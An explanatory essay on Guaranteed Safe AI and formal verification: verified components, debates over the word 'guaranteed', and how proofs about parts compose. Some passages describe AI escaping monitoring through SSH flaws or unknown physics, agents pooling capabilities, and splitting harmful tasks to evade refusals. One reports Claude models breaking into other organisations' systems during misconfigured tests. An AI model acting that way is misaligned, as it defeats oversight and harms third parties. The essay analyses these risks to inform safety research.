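Even this specification needs careful reading. Suppose the billing server has lost contact with the control plane when the company revokes the tablet. The control plane can work out the right list but cannot deliver it, so the server keeps using its old list and accepting the tablet's traffic. The specification must therefore define when a revocation takes effect. It might also require devices to stop accepting connections if they have not refreshed their lists for an hour. ARIA's sketch requires revocation to preserve the rule but leaves this detail to the team. The specification is auditable in the practical sense that an auditor can find this problem by thinking about five devices.

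ARIA chose the control plane because most of the operational risk in these networks lies there. Researchers have already verified WireGuard's protocol and the core security properties of its handshake, the exchange that starts a connection. But nobody has formally verified the control planes of popular products such as Tailscale and Cloudflare's WARP.

### The tractability ladder

ARIA prefers targets that form what it calls a "tractability ladder". The early targets are useful by themselves, and building them gives a team the skills and tools for harder ones.

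The call also sets out a series of targets for a verified SSH server. Administrators use SSH to log in to distant computers, and it runs on nearly all servers. The first target is the code that reads incoming messages, sets up the encrypted connection and checks who is logging in. Verifying that code alone would stop the main kinds of attack by people who have no login. A more ambitious target adds the code that lets several sessions share one connection. The last is a complete server that could replace the one administrators have now, and it would reuse the proofs from the earlier stages. Teams choose each new target after seeing how the last one went, so they can move to harder targets sooner if AI gets better at proofs.

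Two of ARIA's six examples concern AI systems directly. One is a verified output path, which ensures that everything an AI produces passes through a fixed series of checks before it can affect anything outside the system. The proof would show that no output can bypass the checks, but not that the checks recognise danger, so a harmful message could still pass all of them.

The other is a runtime for AI agents, the software environment they act in. Each agent would hold unforgeable tokens for the files, tools and network addresses it may use. ARIA assumes that an attacker may already control the agent, and wants a proof that the agent can act "only with the authority it already holds". An agent with a token for one folder could damage that folder, but it could not open another or give a second agent access that it lacks.

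These two come close to Dalrymple's gatekeeper, but neither needs a world model. All six examples are software, and none requires anyone to model a power grid or define harm. The ladder leads from them to larger programs, and then down towards the chip.

### One slice of cheese

Dougherty had spent years telling people that formal verification was the wrong tool for AI safety. Those people wanted to write human values into a specification and prove that an AI obeyed it. In *July 2024 welcome edition*, Dougherty (2024) explained that GS AI attracted him because its supporters treated safety as a matter of degree. He also admitted a bias, since he had worked a lot with proof tools in his career.

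Dougherty argues for verifying components by comparing security to a stack of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an attack gets through only where the holes line up. If three barriers each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets through. But if one stolen password opens all three, the second and third add no protection against whoever holds it. A proof can make one component solid, or "cheddar" in Dougherty's terms, but the system as a whole still has holes because attackers can exploit a wrong specification or a side channel such as timing.

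Dougherty doesn't expect proofs about large neural networks. He points to a 2024 paper by Gross and colleagues, who proved how accurately very small networks performed a toy task. The computation their best method needed grew only slightly more slowly than the cube of the network's width, so doubling the width meant nearly eight times as much computation. Dougherty treats this as close to a negative result and wants to verify the software around the AI instead. That could include a gatekeeper for code that an AI writes, though he accepts that a superintelligence could probably get past it through side channels. He is betting that AI will become superhuman at writing proofs before it becomes that dangerous.

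If proofs are one imperfect layer, "guaranteed" seems an odd word for the result. Dougherty made this point himself in a comment on Ammann's essay, calling "guaranteed-safe ai" a misnomer because "guarantee doesn't evoke swiss cheese at all". Ammann replied that she didn't think of the approach as layered, and asked him to argue for that view. Dougherty answered that she denies in her essay that GS AI is a panacea, and that he considers anything short of a panacea Swiss cheese. Another commenter suggested that she might accept GS AI as one layer in a wider set of safety measures without seeing it as layered itself.

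Dougherty has the stronger argument about the word "guaranteed". It accurately describes the match between a program and its specification, which he does not dispute, but "guaranteed safe AI" suggests that the world-spec gap is closed as well. Omohundro wants to try to close that gap and, according to Dougherty, wrote in an email that he preferred this to fully embracing layered defence. Omohundro had also suggested the original name of Dougherty's newsletter, *Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Dougherty has since renamed *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2026).

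### Does software security count as AI safety?

Hatfield-Dodds's complaint about counting software security as AI safety applies to nearly everything in ARIA's call. He made a related criticism of GS AI in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, arguing that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody must then show that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means working out directly what could go wrong. Component work largely avoids this second criticism, because ARIA makes every team state its threat model before it proves anything, and the WireGuard example needs no model of the world beyond the network.

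The replies to his first complaint, in the comments on Ammann's essay, start with the theft of AI models. One commenter imagined a developer whose AI is powerful and well behaved enough to help slow a dangerous race towards superintelligence. If a hostile state steals a copy, it can use the AI to defeat that effort. The commenter thought the leading AI companies were nowhere near secure enough to stop a determined state from stealing their models. Another added that the argument works even for people who don't expect superintelligence to kill everyone. A thief with a model's weights can train away its good behaviour, so poor security can undo successful alignment.

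Security also matters for AI control, the attempt to prevent harm even from an AI that is trying to cause it. A control researcher told Dougherty that "my survival plan routes through SSH a lot" and asked him to make sure SSH wasn't broken. If a company monitors an untrusted AI from another machine, a flaw in the connection between the machines might let the AI switch off the monitoring or escape.

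Ammann's argument is about agreements between rivals. Two countries might agree to limit the computing power used to train an AI but distrust each other's reports. Either side could check a proof that a particular data centre stayed under the limit, and the proof would reveal nothing else about the training. This needs trustworthy hardware as well as software, but both are components.

Dougherty concedes part of the objection. Secure infrastructure is good for everyone, so AI safety offers no unique reason to build it. But he argues that AI changes how much security is worth paying for. As an invented example, hardening a power grid might cost $10 billion and prevent $6 billion of damage from ordinary attacks, so it wouldn't be worth doing. If there were also a 1% chance that an escaped AI would do $1 trillion of damage that the hardening would prevent, the expected benefit would rise by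 $10 billion to $16 billion, which exceeds the cost. The result depends heavily on that 1%, and people who disagree about AI risk will disagree about it too.

At least one funder accepts the connection. Schmidt Sciences' *Evan Miyazono* lists Atlas Computing's tool for writing and checking specifications under a programme called AI Safety Science. But Hatfield-Dodds's objection still applies to harm that doesn't require a break-in. An AI can manipulate its users, or give an authorised customer a dangerous design, using only the access it was meant to have and with every component working as specified.

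## A third view: one general method, many narrow guarantees

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, agrees with incrementalists that each guarantee will be narrow. But besides guarantees about software, she wants a great many about physical systems, each with its own world model. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, she argues that one general method could produce narrow applications in many domains.

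### What carries over from one application to the next

Suppose a team has used GS AI to build a controller for an electricity grid and now wants to build one for a chain of warehouses. Its model of the grid is useless there, so it must describe lorries, stock and demand from scratch, and decide what counts as a failure. But it can keep the modelling language, the proof checker, the software that tracks changes to a model, and the AI assistants that help experts write in the language.

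Ammann expects much of the speed to come from the assistants. An assistant might suggest the next piece of a model, or find a surprising case that the specification allows, so that the expert notices the gap. She doesn't want AI to write the models by itself, because a mistaken or scheming AI could then corrupt the model that the verifier relies on.

A model of the grid and its specification can also be reused when a new AI replaces the old one, and only the proof has to be redone. By contrast, developers have to repeat their safety tests for every new AI, as Ammann points out in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with her and her co-author Ben Goldhaber.

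Goldhaber, who worked at FAR AI, an organisation that incubates AI safety research, calls this an "oil spot strategy". People would start where modelling is easiest, with physical infrastructure and software, and spread outwards until the spots join. Ammann grants that no domain is isolated, since people work on the power grid and other systems depend on it. She proposes putting uncertainty at the edges of each model. For example, a grid model that doesn't predict the weather could allow any wind speed from zero to the highest on record. The guarantee would then hold at all those wind speeds, but the controller would have to keep more power stations in reserve than it usually needed.

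### Which AI and which tasks

Ammann limits GS AI to a band of AI capability. The band starts with systems that could greatly help someone cause large-scale harm and that people may no longer be able to deal with directly. Such a system might manipulate its users, copy itself out of its developer's computers, or do the research to improve itself. The band ends where AI could discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. That upper limit makes sense because a world model can contain only the physics that people know. An AI that could send signals through an effect unknown to physicists could obey the model perfectly and still escape.

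Ammann thinks the method suits domains that scientists understand well and that are not dominated by chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids, supply chains and some research and development. It is poorly suited to tasks that depend on individual people, unless there are enough people for their differences to average out.

An electricity grid shows how averaging helps. Suppose each of a million households has a 5% chance of running a kettle at a given moment, independently of the others. Nobody can predict what one household will do, but there is a more than 99.99% chance that between 49,000 and 51,000 kettles will be on, and a controller can plan around that. A chatbot deals with one person at a time, so nothing averages out. The calculation also fails if households stop acting independently, as when half the country puts the kettle on at half-time in a cup final. An AI that could persuade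 many people at once could cause such a surge on purpose.

Ammann doesn't consider GS AI a promising way to make chatbots safe, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety in it. Goldhaber answered "not yet" in the interview, and he hopes the oil spots will eventually reach messier areas of human interaction.

### Safety engineering

In her essay, Ammann describes GS AI as "safety engineering applied to ASL-4 AI", where ASL-4 is a level on Anthropic's scale of dangerous capabilities. She contrasts this with solving alignment, which would mean giving a very advanced AI good goals. With GS AI, engineers would contain the AI securely and still get useful work out of it, without trying to change its goals. Their specification would define which states of a particular system are acceptable. For a power grid, it might require the voltage to stay within a certain range,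 which engineers can write down without a theory of human values.

Her model is civil engineering. She told The Cognitive Revolution that about a quarter of bridges in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Engineers can now put the chance of collapse at less than one in a million, provided nobody exceeds a stated load. A similar guarantee for an AI system would state its conditions and would not depend on knowing the system's intentions.

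The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, pressed Ammann on whether an AI's intentions might be enough. He had tried and failed to argue Anthropic's Claude 3 into doing something nominally harmful, so he wondered whether such a model might already be more ethical than anything people could write in a specification. Ammann thought good character was valuable in a system that many people talk to. But she called it "the wrong type signature", a programming metaphor for the wrong kind of answer, for running a dam or a nuclear plant, because she still wouldn't know how the AI would behave in conditions unlike its training.

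I think she is right about the dam, but the same reasoning cuts the other way.

### A portfolio for an unknown date

Nobody knows when AI will enter Ammann's band, so she argues for an "anytime" portfolio of safety methods that become ready at different times. People will have to rely on existing tests if the danger comes within a year, but something more ambitious may be ready if it comes in four or five. She would use GS AI alongside the older methods, with tests layered on top of it, and she expects it to produce verified hardware and better-protected infrastructure along the way.

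This is a good argument for spending something on GS AI even if it will probably fail, and Ammann claims only that it deserves "serious investment". The argument doesn't show how much to spend, because it also supports any other method with a fair chance of being ready later.

Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) give the idea a work plan in *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*. They saw a significant chance of AI transforming society by 2030, and expected AI to become good at proofs well before then. A team might spend a year building a system to control an industrial process safely, they wrote, when in two years an AI might generate a verified one in an afternoon. They therefore put preparation for future tools ahead of large efforts with the existing ones. Their 14 projects run roughly as follows:

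- Projects 1 to 5 are groundwork: better ways to write specifications, translation between formal languages, provable bounds for machine-learning methods, and formal accounts of engineering and security.
- Projects 6 to 8 include a demonstration that an adversary with stated abilities cannot push some system into an unsafe state, a formal model of mechanical engineering, and a provably unpickable lock.
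- Projects 9 and 10 are a library of reusable safety specifications and a standard process for building GS AI systems.
- Projects 11 to 13 are provable hardware, accurate simulations of real systems, and small networks that are secure from the hardware up.
- Project 14 covers industry standards and hardware that could help enforce treaties.

Their larger aim is to expand what they call the "formally safe zone", which would make an AI takeover harder. They expect most of the demand to come after an AI-powered attack has done real damage, and want working examples ready by then.

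One commenter objected that some of this was far too modest, since proving that a voting mechanism works as designed, for example, would do nothing about bioweapons made with AI. Omohundro replied that the modest stage has to come first. People cannot trust a contract to execute as written unless the software is correct, and they cannot trust the software unless the hardware is unbreakable. So the projects build on each other, but secure hardware and software do not settle what the contracts should forbid.

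Another commenter said the work would take at least a five-to-ten-year Manhattan Project. Omohundro answered that AI would do most of it. The commenter accepted that, but doubted that people would change their habits or replace physical infrastructure fast enough. Omohundro called the human response "the great unknown" and suspected that big changes would not come until AI had caused disasters. That weakens the case that GS AI is useful at any date, because even if AI can produce a proof in an afternoon, the construction needed before it protects anyone may take a decade.

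### Hatfield-Dodds's complaint

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library that around a million developers use. He said in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that he likes formal verification and values a portfolio of approaches. But he objects to overstated claims about it, and he turned down an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* because he disagreed with many of its central claims.

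His main complaint is that advocates discuss closed domains when they argue that GS AI is feasible, but AI in general when they argue that it is important. In the same comment on Ammann's essay, he says they are similarly inconsistent about existing safety methods, presenting GS AI as a complement to them while also calling them irresponsible and inadequate.

A verified grid controller is a fair example of what GS AI might achieve. But a proof about the grid would not stop an AI from persuading a technician to make a virus, which is the kind of harm people fear.

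In his talk, Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software wherever it does a job better than machine learning. He expects a "residual" of jobs where machine learning works better, and somebody will have to handle the risks there. He also doesn't think people can make AI safe by using it only as a tool, because a user can turn the tool into an agent by asking it, in a loop, for the best next action, written as commands for a robot.

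Omohundro replied, also beneath Ammann's essay, that an AI which accepts only formal problems and returns solutions with proofs could do just as well on any problem people want solved. This is a much stronger claim than Ammann makes. If nobody can specify what a safe conversation is, people want help with many problems they can't give such an AI.

Hatfield-Dodds also argued that monitoring a system after deployment would be pointless if anyone really believed the guarantee. I think he is wrong, because the guarantee is relative to a world model and the proof can't rule out errors in that model. A monitor can check for those errors and hand over to a backup controller. He called GS AI "vaporware", meaning a product that exists only in announcements, but said he would love to see a demonstration and perhaps lose his bet.

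### The bet on a lock

The bet concerns project 8, the provably unpickable lock, which Hatfield-Dodds called "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". Beneath Goldhaber and Omohundro's list he offered up to $10,000, at odds of up to ten to one, that nobody would attempt the lock or that it would fail. Omohundro declined, saying that he thought such projects should happen, not that they would. Goldhaber staked $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000, and they agreed these terms:

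- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless somebody has formally verified a design for a mechanical lock, proved that nobody can pick it mechanically, and made at least three consistent copies.
- If the lock exists, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds.
- The proof must cover at least a thousand different keys, and the pickers may study the design beforehand.
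- If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, each man gives half his stake to charity.

The LessWrong forum's team agreed to settle disputes. Commenters soon found that "pick" is hard to define. One asked about an electronic key that senses pressure and adjusts its own shape. Another suggested ruling out a robot arm that takes the real key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. Omohundro suggested designing the lock so that one part reads the key and a separate part checks it. Ordinary locks do both at once, which lock pickers exploit.

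Goldhaber later wrote that his probability of winning had fallen below 10%. He had expected at least one relevant project joining software to a physical device to start within six months, and none had. He did not concede, and the first deadline is the end of December 2026. At these stakes he breaks even with a one-in-eleven chance (about 9%), so he could take the bet without thinking the lock was likely.

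If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried, the result will be weak evidence about whether such a lock is possible. It will be stronger evidence against the idea that generality can come from the method, because a method meant to produce guarantees across the economy needs people willing to apply it, and a lock is one of the smaller things they could start with.

### Dangerous uses and convenient ones

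Part of Ammann's answer meets the complaint. A guarantee can protect a target without restricting the attacker. If a verified controller rejects every command that could cause a blackout, it rejects them whether they come from a criminal, a chatbot or a superintelligence. An argument can therefore combine a closed domain with a general threat without being inconsistent.

How much a collection of such guarantees achieves depends on where the harm comes from. If verified applications prevent eight of ten equally likely kinds of accident, they remove 80% of the accidents. But a hostile AI with ten ways to cause a catastrophe, eight of them blocked, would use one of the other two. The proofs would still reduce the risk if those two were slower or easier to detect, but not necessarily by 80%.

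The gaps also follow a pattern, because Ammann selects domains that people can model. Some of these, such as power and water, are also places where an attack would be terrible, so the collection would be more than convenient. But she leaves out tasks that depend on what individual people do, even though AI's ability to exploit human psychology is one of her own reasons for thinking AI in this band is too dangerous to deal with directly.

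A commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post had described this gap in an essay years earlier. In its example, someone builds an impregnable fortress, and an AI persuades them to give up their goals with an extremely convincing but wrong argument, while every theorem about the walls remains true.

Ammann would defend against this by keeping the AI from talking freely to people, for instance by accepting only answers that are provably unique. That may work, but it restricts how people use AI. It gives no guarantee about the uses it rules out, and other people may continue them. One critic of her essay asked her to say so more directly if the proposal amounted to not building such systems.

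Omohundro wrote that an AI that cannot prove its plan safe "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". Another commenter thought that applying this rule to every potentially dangerous use would be "cripplingly uncompetitive", even after a massive effort to improve verification. If so, people would have strong reasons to break the rule, and somebody would have to enforce it. Adding more verified applications wouldn't do that. For example, a power company could run a verified grid controller and still give an unverified agent an email account and a budget.

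The complaint shows that Ammann's kind of generality extends only as far as people can write models and specifications. That is consistent with her statement that GS AI is no panacea. Maximalists would get what they want only if Goldhaber's oil spots spread to persuasion and other open-ended dealings with people, and he told The Cognitive Revolution that he was very uncertain whether they could.

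## Whether proofs about parts add up to a proof about the whole

Goldhaber's oil spots can join only if guarantees about neighbouring systems combine into a guarantee about the whole group. Tegmark and Omohundro make the same assumption when they describe easy verification projects as steps towards AGI that carries its own proof. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) suggests that people might verify an AI system's design by combining guarantees about its components "according to their connections", but also that researchers lacked the formal "algebra" to define and compare such designs. Parts of that algebra now exist, but they apply only under certain conditions.

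### The rule for two parts

A part rarely works correctly in all circumstances. A pump controller, for example, may keep the pressure safe only if it receives sensible commands. Assume-guarantee reasoning deals with this by proving that each part works correctly if the parts around it do, then combining these conditional proofs. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli formulated the method in 1985. Each part has a contract, which consists of an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that holds if the assumption does.

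The simplest rule has two premises:

- Part 1 guarantees P in any system where A is true.
- Part 2 guarantees A, whatever the rest of the system does.

It follows that the two parts together guarantee P.

Suppose a water company's pump controller keeps the pressure below 10 bar as long as no command exceeds 3,000 revolutions a minute. A filter in front of it discards every command above 3,000. With both in place, the pressure stays below 10 bar. The engineers who verified the controller never had to read the filter's code. If the company replaces the filter, someone only has to prove that the new one discards the same commands. This is how incrementalists would like all verification to work, with each proof done once and reused.

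But *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) points out that the rule does not support circular reasoning, in which each part relies on the other. "If A then B" and "if B then A" are both true when A and B are both false, so together they prove neither A nor B. Suppose two programs forward messages to each other, and each sends only valid messages as long as it receives only valid messages. If a corrupt message is already going round, both programs will forward it forever without breaking their contracts.

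Induction over time closes this gap. The engineers prove that each program's first message is valid. They also prove a stronger contract for each program, that its message at step t + 1 is valid if every message it received up to step t was valid. It follows that the messages at step 2 are valid, then those at step 3, and so on. According to *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022), Misra and Chandy used induction over time to justify circular rules as early as 1981. The paper's tool, Timepiece, includes time explicitly in the contracts for a network's parts, so users do not have to decide which part to verify first.

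### When parts amplify each other

A message is either valid or not. Quantities such as voltage need a further condition, because two parts can make each other worse.

Let x and y be the largest disturbances in two neighbouring districts of a power grid, in any convenient unit. Both are finite and neither is negative. The engineers of each district have proved a contract:

x ≤ 2 + 0.5y

y ≤ 1 + 0.8x

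So the first district's disturbance is at most 2, plus half of whatever is happening next door. Putting the second contract into the first gives x ≤ 2 + 0.5(1 + 0.8x), which is x ≤ 2.5 + 0.4x. Subtracting 0.4x from both sides leaves 0.6x ≤ 2.5, so x is at most about 4.17, and y is at most about 4.33. The two conditional contracts have produced an unconditional guarantee. (The subtraction is valid only because x is finite, which somebody has to prove separately.)

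Raising 0.5 to 1.5 makes the first district more sensitive to its neighbour. The same substitution then gives x ≤ 3.5 + 1.2x, which is true for every non-negative x. Disturbances of x = 1,000 and y = 800 satisfy both contracts, and so do disturbances a million times larger, so the contracts together no longer limit how large the disturbances can be.

The difference lies in the product of the gains, which are the factors by which each district passes on the other's disturbance. When the product is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, a disturbance shrinks each time it travels round the loop. When it is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, a disturbance can grow by a fifth each time. When the product is just below 1, the bound is weak. If the first gain is 1.2, for example, the product is 0.96 and x could be as high as 80. Induction over time doesn't help when the product is above 1, because it gives a larger bound for each successive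 step and no bound that holds for all of them.

The real grid might still be stable, since the contracts describe only the worst case. But nobody could prove that it is stable from the contracts, and neither district's engineers could find the problem by studying their own proof.

Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2005), in *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks*, extended this kind of condition to any number of parts. They put all the gains into a matrix. When the gains are multipliers, as here, the whole network is stable if the matrix's spectral radius is below 1. The spectral radius is the long-run factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks on each pass through the network.

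Checking the parts in pairs is not enough. For example, three districts might each have a contract that limits its disturbance to 1 plus 0.6 times the sum of the disturbances in the other two. For any two districts alone, the product of the 0.6 factors is 0.36, and neither disturbance can exceed 2.5. With all three connected, the spectral radius is 1.2, and a disturbance of 1,000 in every district satisfies all the contracts, so adding a verified district to a provably stable pair removes the guarantee.

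This partly supports the incrementalists. The proofs about single districts remain valid, and a computer can recalculate the spectral radius almost instantly. But someone who can see the whole network has to redo the calculation whenever anything joins or changes its gains.

### Composing certificates of stability

Engineers often prove that a system is stable with a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of the system. The number is zero at the desired resting point and positive everywhere else, and it keeps falling unless an outside disturbance pushes it up. The energy of a marble rolling in a bowl with friction is such a function. Engineers can use it to prove that the marble will come to rest at the bottom without calculating its path.

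Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, turn Lyapunov functions into contracts, each with an assumption that limits the disturbance entering a part and a guarantee that limits what the part passes on. The wiring between the parts needs its own certificate, which must show that the parts' guarantees, together with the assumption about the outside world, imply every part's assumption, and that the parts' guarantees imply the guarantee wanted for the whole. They prove that certified parts joined by certified wiring make a certified whole. Their scheme covers both software that moves between separate states and machines that obey differential equations. It also lets engineers certify a simplified version of a system and transfer the certificate to the detailed one, provided the simplified version tracks it faithfully.

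Lyapunov certificates always combine in this way, but the combined certificate does not always show that the system is stable. Connecting parts can reduce the rate at which their Lyapunov functions fall, so the designers must check that there is "enough slack" for the whole system to remain stable. Suppose a function falls at a rate equal to its own value, and each layer of connections subtracts 40% of the original rate. Two layers leave 20%, but a third brings the losses to 120%, and the certificate no longer shows that the system is stable. Checking the slack serves the same purpose here as checking the product of the gains did for the two districts.

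The paper's worked example connects two systems in sequence, with no feedback from the second to the first. Control theorists already knew that stability carries over in that case. Capucci and Myers leave practical tools to future work. Someone also has to find a Lyapunov function for each part, and stability means that a system settles near a chosen state, whether or not that state is good for anyone. Still, the paper makes progress on the missing algebra. ARIA funded both authors, and in its 2026 programme thesis it calls this type of mathematics "our bet" for modelling software, machines and uncertain surroundings in one language.

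### How sound parts can make an unsound whole

The theorems apply once people have written the right contracts and connected the right parts. Most failures of composition come from mistakes in the contracts or the connections.

A component's contract may omit a property that another component relies on. Suppose a pump controller is safe only if its pressure readings are less than a second old, while the sensor's contract guarantees accurate readings but doesn't mention delay. If the controller's engineers wrote down their assumption, the combined proof will fail and somebody will notice. If they took it for granted, both components' proofs will pass, and the controller may act on a reading from ten minutes ago.

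A component may also have a contract that it doesn't satisfy. AGREE, a tool for combining contracts layer by layer, assumes that the lowest-layer contracts hold. Engineers have to check them separately, typically by testing or by reading the code. *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (2016) warns that mistakes at this stage can make the system-level proof wrong. It proposes translating the contracts automatically into the language of each component's code, because people make errors when they translate them by hand.

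Some harms arise only when parts act together. Six 40-tonne lorries may each obey a road's weight limit, but together they will overload a bridge that holds 200 tonnes. AI agents can combine in a similar way. Suppose a company lets one agent read medical records but not use the internet, and lets another use the internet but not read the records. Neither can publish a record alone, but together they can if the first can send notes to the second.

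Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a general version of this, in which two agents pool what they have and reach a forbidden capability that neither could reach alone. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. Of 900 recorded runs of AI systems using several tools on ordinary tasks, 42.6% included a step that needed two or more capabilities at once. That figure doesn't measure how often such steps are dangerous.

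There is also evidence that combining parts can be dangerous. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) cites an experiment in which combinations of language models produced vulnerable code in 43% of trials, compared with 3% for single models. In another experiment it cites, models refused at least 88% of harmful tasks when they saw the whole task, but at most 17% when researchers split the tasks into harmless-looking pieces and gave each piece to a separate session.

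These results show that a system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. Assume-guarantee reasoning is still valid, because it requires somebody to state the property wanted for the whole system and then find contracts for the parts that imply it. For the medical records, the missing contract would limit what the agent with the records may put in its notes. Spera also gives a fast algorithm for finding everything that a set of capabilities can reach. But the algorithm needs a complete list of the ways capabilities combine, and nobody has such a list for agents that can write their own programs and talk to people.

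This matters for the claim that narrow work builds towards a general guarantee, because a component verified today will contribute to a later proof about the whole only if its contract includes something that proof needs. A proof that a mail server never reads outside its own memory helps to show that nobody can hijack the server. But it contributes almost nothing to a proof that an AI won't defraud people by email, and proving the same thing about more mail servers wouldn't change that.

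An attack can also come through a layer that the model leaves out. Proofs about software usually treat memory as a set of cells that change only when a program writes to them, but a real memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of the chip so rapidly that it disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows, which may belong to another program, and flips bits there. The attacker never writes outside their own memory, so the attack can succeed even when a proof that programs can't make such writes is correct. Better contracts between the programs wouldn't have helped, because the interference happens in the chip, which is part of the trusted computing base.

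Finally, people may assemble the parts wrongly. In 2026, Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that a misconfiguration had connected supposedly offline tests of its Claude models to the open internet, where the models broke into other organisations' systems. A proof about a sealed test environment does not apply to one with an open connection. The kind of wiring certificate that Capucci and Myers describe covers only a diagram, so somebody still has to check that the actual cables and settings match it.

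### Parts that nobody can specify

Assume-guarantee reasoning needs a contract for every part, and for some parts of AI systems nobody knows how to write one. Sanjit Seshia, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and his colleagues illustrate the problem with a car's automatic emergency brake. A camera takes pictures of the road, a neural network detects vehicles and pedestrians, and a controller applies the brakes. Engineers can specify the controller. To specify the network in the same way, they would need a formal definition of a pedestrian in an image, which may be impossible to write. Without that definition there is no statement to prove, so faster computers or better provers would not help.

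Seshia and his colleagues propose starting with the whole car, which must keep a minimum distance from every object. Engineers can state this requirement precisely. They then work backwards to find what the network must do for the car to meet it.

Suppose the car travels at 20 metres a second, takes half a second to react, and then slows by 5 metres a second every second. It covers 10 metres before braking and another 40 while braking. The network must therefore detect any stationary obstacle in the car's path by the time it is 50 metres plus the minimum distance away. The network can misidentify a cyclist or overlook a parked van 200 metres ahead without breaking this contract. The proof about the car requires only this contract, which demands much less than recognising every pedestrian.

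Deriving the contract doesn't show that the network meets it. A proof would require a model of how road scenes become images and a way to analyse a network with perhaps 60 million parameters. Without a proof, engineers can still use the contract to improve their tests by searching for realistic scenes in which the network fails. They can vary the time of day or the colour of the car in front, for example.

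Researchers can often show only that a learned part meets its contract with a certain probability. The chances of failure can add up, so with 50 parts that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking their contracts, the guarantee is only a 95% chance that every contract holds. Backup parts may share a weakness, as when fog impairs both a camera and a laser scanner. Seshia and his colleagues say it is still an open question when two such parts make a system more reliable. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, notes that existing tools for manipulating contracts cannot show whether the contracts hold for complex learned systems in realistic environments.

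Starting with the whole also reverses the order in which incrementalists work. The engineers know what to prove about the network only because someone has already specified safe behaviour for the car. If nobody can specify safe behaviour for a general AI, nobody can derive the contracts its parts would need, and people who verify parts have to guess which properties will matter. They can guess well for containers and proof checkers, which almost any scheme would use, but they have little basis for guessing about the parts that make an AI's decisions.

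### From a mask factory to safety at large

In the July 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Nathan Labenz told Dalrymple that he had always struggled to get from small proofs to large-scale safety. He believed, and found amazing, the proof that one Amazon customer cannot break out of a container, a sealed-off part of a shared computer, and interfere with another customer's. But he couldn't see how even a growing number of such proofs would provide "at a macro level the safeguards that we really want". Dalrymple planned to have AI build small neural networks that each do one job. This seemed to Labenz to make the problem harder, because it is difficult to prove much about even a small network.

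Dalrymple first replied by going through the ways a rogue AI might attack and asking what would defend against each, rather than by discussing how to combine proofs. Cyberattacks are the main concern for now, and he considers them fundamentally defendable. Against an engineered disease, he would rely on keeping the particles away from people, with masks and with buildings that use higher air pressure to keep contaminated air out. This equipment is expensive, so he imagines a superintelligence running factories around the world to produce it. People would then have to prove that the factories make masks and cannot make drones, instead of proving that a particular genetic sequence is harmless.

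This answers part of Labenz's question well. A mask protects its wearer whether or not anybody has verified the power grid, so its value doesn't depend on completing a larger proof. Where proofs do have to combine, they can do so in the easy way. Dalrymple suggests a factory that builds mask factories, and the guarantee about what it builds would supply the assumption for the proof about each mask factory. The first proof doesn't need to assume anything from the later ones, so there is no circular dependency to check.

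But "able to make only masks" is a demanding specification. Although a machine that can only cut and weld fabric might meet it, a hall of general-purpose robots would not, because the robots could assemble drones if someone changed their program and delivered the parts. The proof would have to cover the tools, the supplies and the means of changing the software, as well as the current program.

The proof would also leave open how much safety the masks bring. Suppose each person with a new disease would infect three others. Masks that halve transmission reduce this to 1.5, so the outbreak still grows. If better air handling halves it again, the figure falls to 0.75 and the outbreak dies out. Neither measure would be enough alone, but together they work for the same reason that the two districts were stable when the product of their gains was below 1. But each halving is an estimate that depends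 on how the disease spreads and whether people wear the masks, and a theorem about the factory doesn't cover either of these.

Dalrymple has therefore explained how narrow proofs can reduce a large risk, which is all that incrementalists need, but not how they add up to a guarantee. He used his judgement to list the attacks, and neither masks nor secure software would stop an AI that gets its way by bribing officials.

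Later in the interview Dalrymple described something closer to what maximalists want, though he said the work was still almost all theory. A superintelligence would use assume-guarantee reasoning "across multiple scales" to prove that a disaster is improbable if current science is true. Software would check the proof, and people would audit only the scientific assumptions it rests on. He expects those assumptions to be "barely comprehensible", and only to the scientific community as a whole. An auditor could find the flaw in the water company's revocation rule by thinking about five devices, but no single person could audit a specification of that size.

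## What verified software has withstood and what AI has done to its cost

Nobody has written a specification like the one Dalrymple describes, so it hasn't been tested against attackers. Smaller specifications have been tested this way, and some of the best evidence comes from HACMS, a DARPA project in which hackers spent weeks attacking vehicles that ran verified code. Dalrymple credits the project with producing software free of exploitable bugs.

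### Attacks on a helicopter

The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS) ran from 2012 to 2017. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) explains that it aimed to produce highly reliable software for vehicles. Engineers rebuilt the software of a quadcopter, some ground vehicles and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. DARPA brought in a red team of hackers to try to break into the vehicles, and they had little trouble with the original software.

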